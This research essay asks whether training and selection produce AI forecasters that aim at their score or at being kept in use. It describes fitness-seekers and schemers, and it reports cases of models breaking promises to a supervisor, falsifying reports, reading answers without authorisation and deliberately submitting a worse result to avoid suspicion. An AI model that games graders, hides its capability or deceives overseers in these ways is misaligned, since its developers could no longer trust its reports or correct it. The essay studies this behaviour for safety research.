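Selection for score is unlikely to create a system that aims at its score, but it could make one more common if training had already produced it. In experiments from 2026, none of which tested forecasters, training made language models more likely to do whatever they believed their graders rewarded.

### Three forecasters with the same record

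Suppose a company asks equal numbers of questions about business and sports, and every event starts at a probability of 0.5. Publishing a forecast moves the probability of a business event three quarters of the way towards that forecast, as in the earlier example, but doesn't affect sports events. Three systems forecast 1 on every business question and 0.5 on every sports question, so each has an expected Brier loss of about 0.19.

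The habitual forecaster is overconfident about business and cautious about sport, and it takes no account of its influence. The score maximizer works out how readers would respond to each possible forecast and gives the one with the best expected score. The fitness-seeker wants whatever causes it to be selected. In this case it wants the company to keep using it, and it has noticed that the company keeps the system with the best score. (A forecast of 0 would score just as well on the business questions. Assume that all three systems prefer 1.)

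The company can't tell these systems apart until it asks a different kind of question.

| Question | Habitual forecaster | Score maximizer | Fitness-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, published | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport, published | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Business, sealed until the event is over | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sport, but the event responds like a business event | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Business, published, but the company will drop any system that forecasts above 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

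Sealing the forecasts raises the habitual forecaster's expected loss to 0.5. The score maximizer and the fitness-seeker both switch to an honest forecast of 0.5 because they can no longer influence the event. A backtest would therefore reject the harmless habitual forecaster and pass the two systems that influence events on purpose.

The rule against bold forecasts separates the score maximizer from the fitness-seeker. The score maximizer still forecasts 1, with an expected loss of 0.125, and is dropped, while the fitness-seeker accepts a loss of 0.245 to stay in use. However, a score maximizer that cared about its record over many years might also avoid being dropped, so this question can identify a score maximizer only if it cares only about the current forecast.

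*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post about how training shapes motives, makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. *From personas to intentions* argues that telling motives apart requires two further kinds of evidence: what happens inside the model, and what the model does when an experimenter puts the possible motives in conflict. The new questions in the table provide the second kind.

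Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, divides fitness-seekers by what they want:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the whole group of actions that training scores together.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action alone, where the return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less.
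- A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the system that developers put to work, even if that means giving up reward.

The difference between the first two disappears if training gives a single reward at the end, as when a model writes one forecast and receives one score. A system that seeks deployment, like the fitness-seeker in the table, differs from both because it can have a reason to score worse.

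### Why one general aim might win

The main argument for the strong conclusion is that one general aim can replace many habits. A forecaster that relies on habits needs a suitable one for each topic and has none for a new topic. A score maximizer only has to predict how readers will react, which it can do for new topics too.

Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect fitness-seekers. First, a pattern of thought that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than one that applies only in a few. Second, a fitness-seeker does no unnecessary reasoning. A schemer, which tries to be selected only because this serves some long-term goal, has to keep checking whether being selected still serves that goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the check is useless and may disappear, leaving a system that simply wants to be selected. Redwood Research also considers it far from certain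 that fitness-seekers will arise at all, since a collection of narrower motives could produce equally good behaviour.

*Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, turns the first reason into mathematics. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about what will be rewarded and those in which it doesn't. If p is the share of attempts that include such reasoning, then

expected reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l,

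where r is the average reward with the reasoning and l is the average reward without it. Training raises p as long as r is greater than l. But training also improves the model's local skills, which raises l and can close the gap before p has grown much.

The variety of training topics can determine whether topic-specific skills or a general habit of reasoning about reward becomes stronger. Suppose practice on one topic strengthens the skill for that topic by one unit and the general habit by 0.05 units on every topic. After practice on 100 topics, each topic-specific skill has gained one unit and the general habit has gained five. In the toy model, the general habit prevails when the number of training environments exceeds a critical value, which is higher if the habit is rarer at the start.

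The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward helps at first and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. *Physics of RL* notes that a model could get full reward without any concept of reward, by memorising a good action for every training environment. It recommends checking these assumptions in small, controlled training runs before relying on the model.

For a forecaster that trains on settled questions, r and l should usually be equal. Working out which forecast will score best gives the same answer as working out what happened, so training does not favour the extra reasoning. The exception is questions whose recorded answers are wrong. Suppose 2% of questions have predictable errors of this kind. A forecaster that gives the correct answers to these questions with 95% confidence has a Brier loss of about 0.90 on them, while one that anticipates the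 errors has a loss of almost zero. Anticipating the errors improves the average over all questions by 0.018, nearly as much as Turtel and colleagues' training did.

Flawed questions could therefore train a forecaster to predict how its answers will be graded. This is still far from influencing events, because the forecaster is only predicting a faulty record. But a system that has learned to work out what the grader will reward might keep doing so after deployment, when the rewarded behavior could include influencing the event it is forecasting.

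The argument from generality also requires the system to be able to recognise what gets it selected, which is becoming easier. A leading model can learn what a Brier score is, infer that a customer will compare forecasters and recognise that people act on forecasts. A capable score maximizer could work out exactly which topics to be overconfident on, which the habitual forecaster in the example needed luck to get right.

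### How much can selection build?

Selection depends on what systems do, not why they do it. If the company asks only the two original kinds of question, it has no basis for preferring the score maximizer to the habitual forecaster. If 5% of its questions are sealed business questions, the score maximizer's average loss is 0.0125 lower than the habitual forecaster's. With two independent errors of the size that Dominus's analysis implies for Cassi's system, the score maximizer would finish ahead about 84% of the time. So selection can favour a general aim over a habit, but only to the extent that the questions expose the habit's mistakes.

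Selection can also add only a limited amount of information to a system. Picking one of the 527 systems that Dominus compared supplies at most log₂ 527, or about nine, bits of information, enough to settle nine yes-or-no features of a design. If a planner built from random parts needed just 50 such features to be right, each with an even chance, about one candidate in 10¹⁵ would succeed, and a field of 527 would almost certainly contain none.

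Most of those nine bits would also concern skill or luck. Suppose selection changes the share of influential forecasters from p to s. The information it supplies about influence is

s log₂(s/p) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

In the example where a developer kept the top 20 of 100 forecasters, the choice supplied at most 2.3 bits. When neither luck nor skill affected the ranking, the influencers' share rose from 10% to 50%, which is 0.74 bits by the formula. When influence was slight and forecasters also differed in luck and skill, the share rose only to 10.6%, which is about 0.0003 bits.

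Training supplies far more information than selection does. The answers to the 7,076 past questions that Turtel and colleagues used would hold up to 7,076 bits if each were yes or no, and the underlying language model had already learned from a vast amount of text. So if a forecaster contains a planner, training is much more likely than selection to have produced it.

This doesn't refute the strong conclusion, because selection may only need to find an existing planner. If one candidate in 500 were a score maximizer, a field of 527 would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one, and nine bits would be enough to pick it out. Hudson suggests that search or generalisation could produce the first score maximizers, which fits this version of the argument. The chance of selecting one still depends on how much it can raise its score by influencing events, which is probably very little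 on today's leaderboards.

A small change may also turn a capable model into a score maximizer. A developer could instruct a model to predict how readers would respond to five possible forecasts and then submit the one with the best expected score. One sentence is enough because the model can already predict readers' responses, estimate probabilities and apply scoring rules. Selection would have no realistic chance of building those abilities, but connecting them takes little information.

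Choices among training recipes can accumulate too. A developer that picked the best of eight recipes every month would supply up to three bits of selection a month, or 180 bits over five years, if later recipes kept what earlier ones had gained. But if the developer compared the recipes on backtests, none of that selection would reward influence. It might instead favour methods that make models better at planning in general, which would make a later score maximizer more effective.

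Switching from settled questions to live ones takes only one bit of selection, but it could have a large effect. If the published forecasts could affect the live events, Treutlein and Hudson's analysis implies that reinforcement learning would favour the best-scoring forecast over the accurate one. Training could then produce a system that aims at its score without further selection. A developer might make the switch because live training gave better scores, without noticing why.

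### Does accurate prediction require a goal?

An accurate forecaster needs to know a lot about the world, but it may not need goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that prediction is a comparatively simple objective to instil, where simplicity is measured by how much a model must add once it understands the world. A model trained to predict text needs to add almost nothing, while one trained to satisfy human preferences must also learn what people want, which is complicated.

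A deceptive system with some unrelated long-term goal could predict well during training in order to survive it. Such a system might have an advantage if its goal were much simpler than the one its developers intended, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that this advantage is small or absent when the intended goal is prediction.

They add that a predictor must also know where its observations come from, which they call its "camera". For a forecaster, the camera is the process that settles questions, such as an official reading a government statistic. Training may not make clear how the camera works in unfamiliar situations. For example, it may not be clear whether the forecaster should predict the true value or the published one if someone tampers with the statistic. They suggest keeping data collection as simple as possible so that the intended goal stays easy to learn.

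This argument is a good reason not to expect hidden long-term goals in forecasters, but a weaker reason not to expect score maximizers. Hubinger and colleagues list a loss-minimizing agent separately from a predictive model, and put both in the group without deceptive goals. Minimizing a loss is also a simple objective. Rubi and Johannes's point that honest reporting avoids an extra calculation better distinguishes the predictive model from the loss minimizer, but it depends on a small difference in complexity.

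Even an agent that minimizes its loss might forecast honestly after deployment. In Hubinger and colleagues' description, it predicts what the training set would contain if it were still in training. No forecast can change an answer already in the training set, so an agent that treated every question this way would have no reason to influence events. It would become dangerous only if it aimed instead at the score its live forecasts receive. As with Rubi and Johannes's two policies, training on past data doesn't determine which it will do.

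Most current forecasters have also gone through reinforcement learning, which weakens the case for expecting them to be pure predictors. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways it could turn a predictor into an agent. A model that can predict people with goals already has some machinery for pursuing goals, and training might lead the model to use that machinery to choose its own answers. Or training might reward such a specific kind of answer that a predictor of those answers would take more information to describe than a simple agent that works out what gets rewarded. They consider it plausible but uncertain that models remain predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mixing in ordinary prediction during training, or penalising departures from the original model, might help keep them predictors.

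### Must a predictor model itself?

A forecaster can influence an event on purpose only if it takes account of its own forecast. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system that models the world without any concept of "me". Such a system could know that people act on forecasts without knowing that it makes any. A commenter on the post agrees that the system would probably not develop goals of its own, but says that nobody knows how to build one.

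Readers of Demski's story about the prediction machine disagreed over whether such a machine would become self-aware without anyone intending it. One argued that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor might learn that a certain machine makes forecasts but not recognise that machine as itself, just as having a brain doesn't teach a person how brains work.

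Another reader replied that such a predictor would hold the same information twice, in the machinery that produces its forecasts and in its description of the machine. Training tends to favour simple models, so it might merge the two, and the predictor would then connect the machine's forecasts with its own. The sceptic answered that a predictor can use its machinery without representing it as an object in the world. Neither side had an experiment that settled the matter.

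*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* considers a system that learned to fill in missing parts of files and then started interacting with people. If the system included those interactions in its model of the world, it might begin to give manipulative answers. A comment on the post objects that training corrects any forecast that is worse now, even if it would make later forecasts easier, so training creates no pressure towards manipulation. Krueger and colleagues' learners usually ignored the later benefit for the same reason, until selection was added. But the objection applies to training, and a system could still generalise unexpectedly afterwards.

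Removing a predictor's concept of "me" wouldn't prevent every self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose its model of the world includes a machine whose forecasts always come true, but doesn't identify that machine as the predictor itself. Asked about a bank run, the predictor might start with a hypothetical forecast of 30% from the machine, work out how depositors would respond, and find that the probability of a run was no longer 30%. It would then revise the hypothetical forecast until it matched the resulting probability. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, this process could end at any of the three accurate forecasts.

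Such a predictor has found a fixed point, but it isn't a score maximizer, because it never compared the forecasts' expected scores. Some warnings about self-fulfilling predictors don't clearly distinguish finding a fixed point from maximizing score. A predictor must model its own influence to use it on purpose, but an honest forecaster also needs to model its influence to forecast accurately.

For today's systems, self-awareness is probably the easier step. Developers often tell a model that it is a forecasting system, and a model with search tools might find its own earlier forecasts online. Determining what a model does with that information is harder and requires more than theory.

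### Do trained models pursue what gets rewarded?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed how the model behaved. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developers, so the researchers made the grader's rewards differ from what the developers wanted.

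They first trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's preferences. They taught these beliefs through training because a capable model may treat a preference stated in a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised such a test and gave the answer users were supposed to prefer.

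Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more strongly on average. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the later versions became more sensitive to graders in particular, not just easier to persuade.

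The researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
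| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader's rewards. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

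Rewarding models for cheating also made them more sensitive to graders. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding-style choice, which was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

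Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster from the same model, gpt-oss-120b. It may have started with some sensitivity to graders, even though their own training gave it no reason to influence events. The most plausible way for score maximizers to enter a field of forecasters is for a developer to build on a general model that has already learned to pursue reward on other tasks. This is only a possibility, because nobody running these experiments checked whether the tendency carried over to forecasting.

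The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Coding also gives models more chances to benefit from thinking about their grader than settled forecasting questions do, because coding tests are often incomplete. Teaching a model false beliefs could change it in other ways, although Højmark and colleagues checked several alternative explanations for the trend and found none that accounted for it. The versions of o3 they tested had also not gone through safety training, which might weaken the tendency or only teach models when to hide it.

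Evidence from other models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model was using the representation to earn reward, which is stronger evidence than a written remark about graders.

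In another cited case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A pure score maximizer would have taken the perfect score. Giving up score to avoid suspicion is closer to the fitness-seeker's forecast of 0.6, but one incident doesn't establish a stable motive. A forecaster that could access the record used to settle a question would have a similar opportunity.

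*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could make models' behaviour depend more on whether they thought someone was watching, even though the training didn't reward scheming.

These experiments all concern training, so they make it more likely that some candidates already pursue reward, but they don't show that customers or leaderboards would select those candidates. They also test whether a model does what a grader rewards, whereas a score maximizer that influences events must change the facts the grader uses.

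Højmark and colleagues' method could test forecasters more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a forecaster that people act on its published forecasts and another that its forecasts stay sealed, then ask both about events like the one in the worked example, where 0.5 is accurate in either case. An honest forecaster would forecast 0.5 both times, and a habitually overconfident one would forecast 0.9 both times. A score maximizer would forecast 0.5 when it believed its forecasts were sealed and 1 when it believed people would act on them. Teaching a third copy that customers drop bold forecasters could help identify a fitness-seeker.

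A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get models to use the beliefs the researchers had taught them, so a forecaster that gave 0.5 every time might be honest or might have failed to apply what it had learned.
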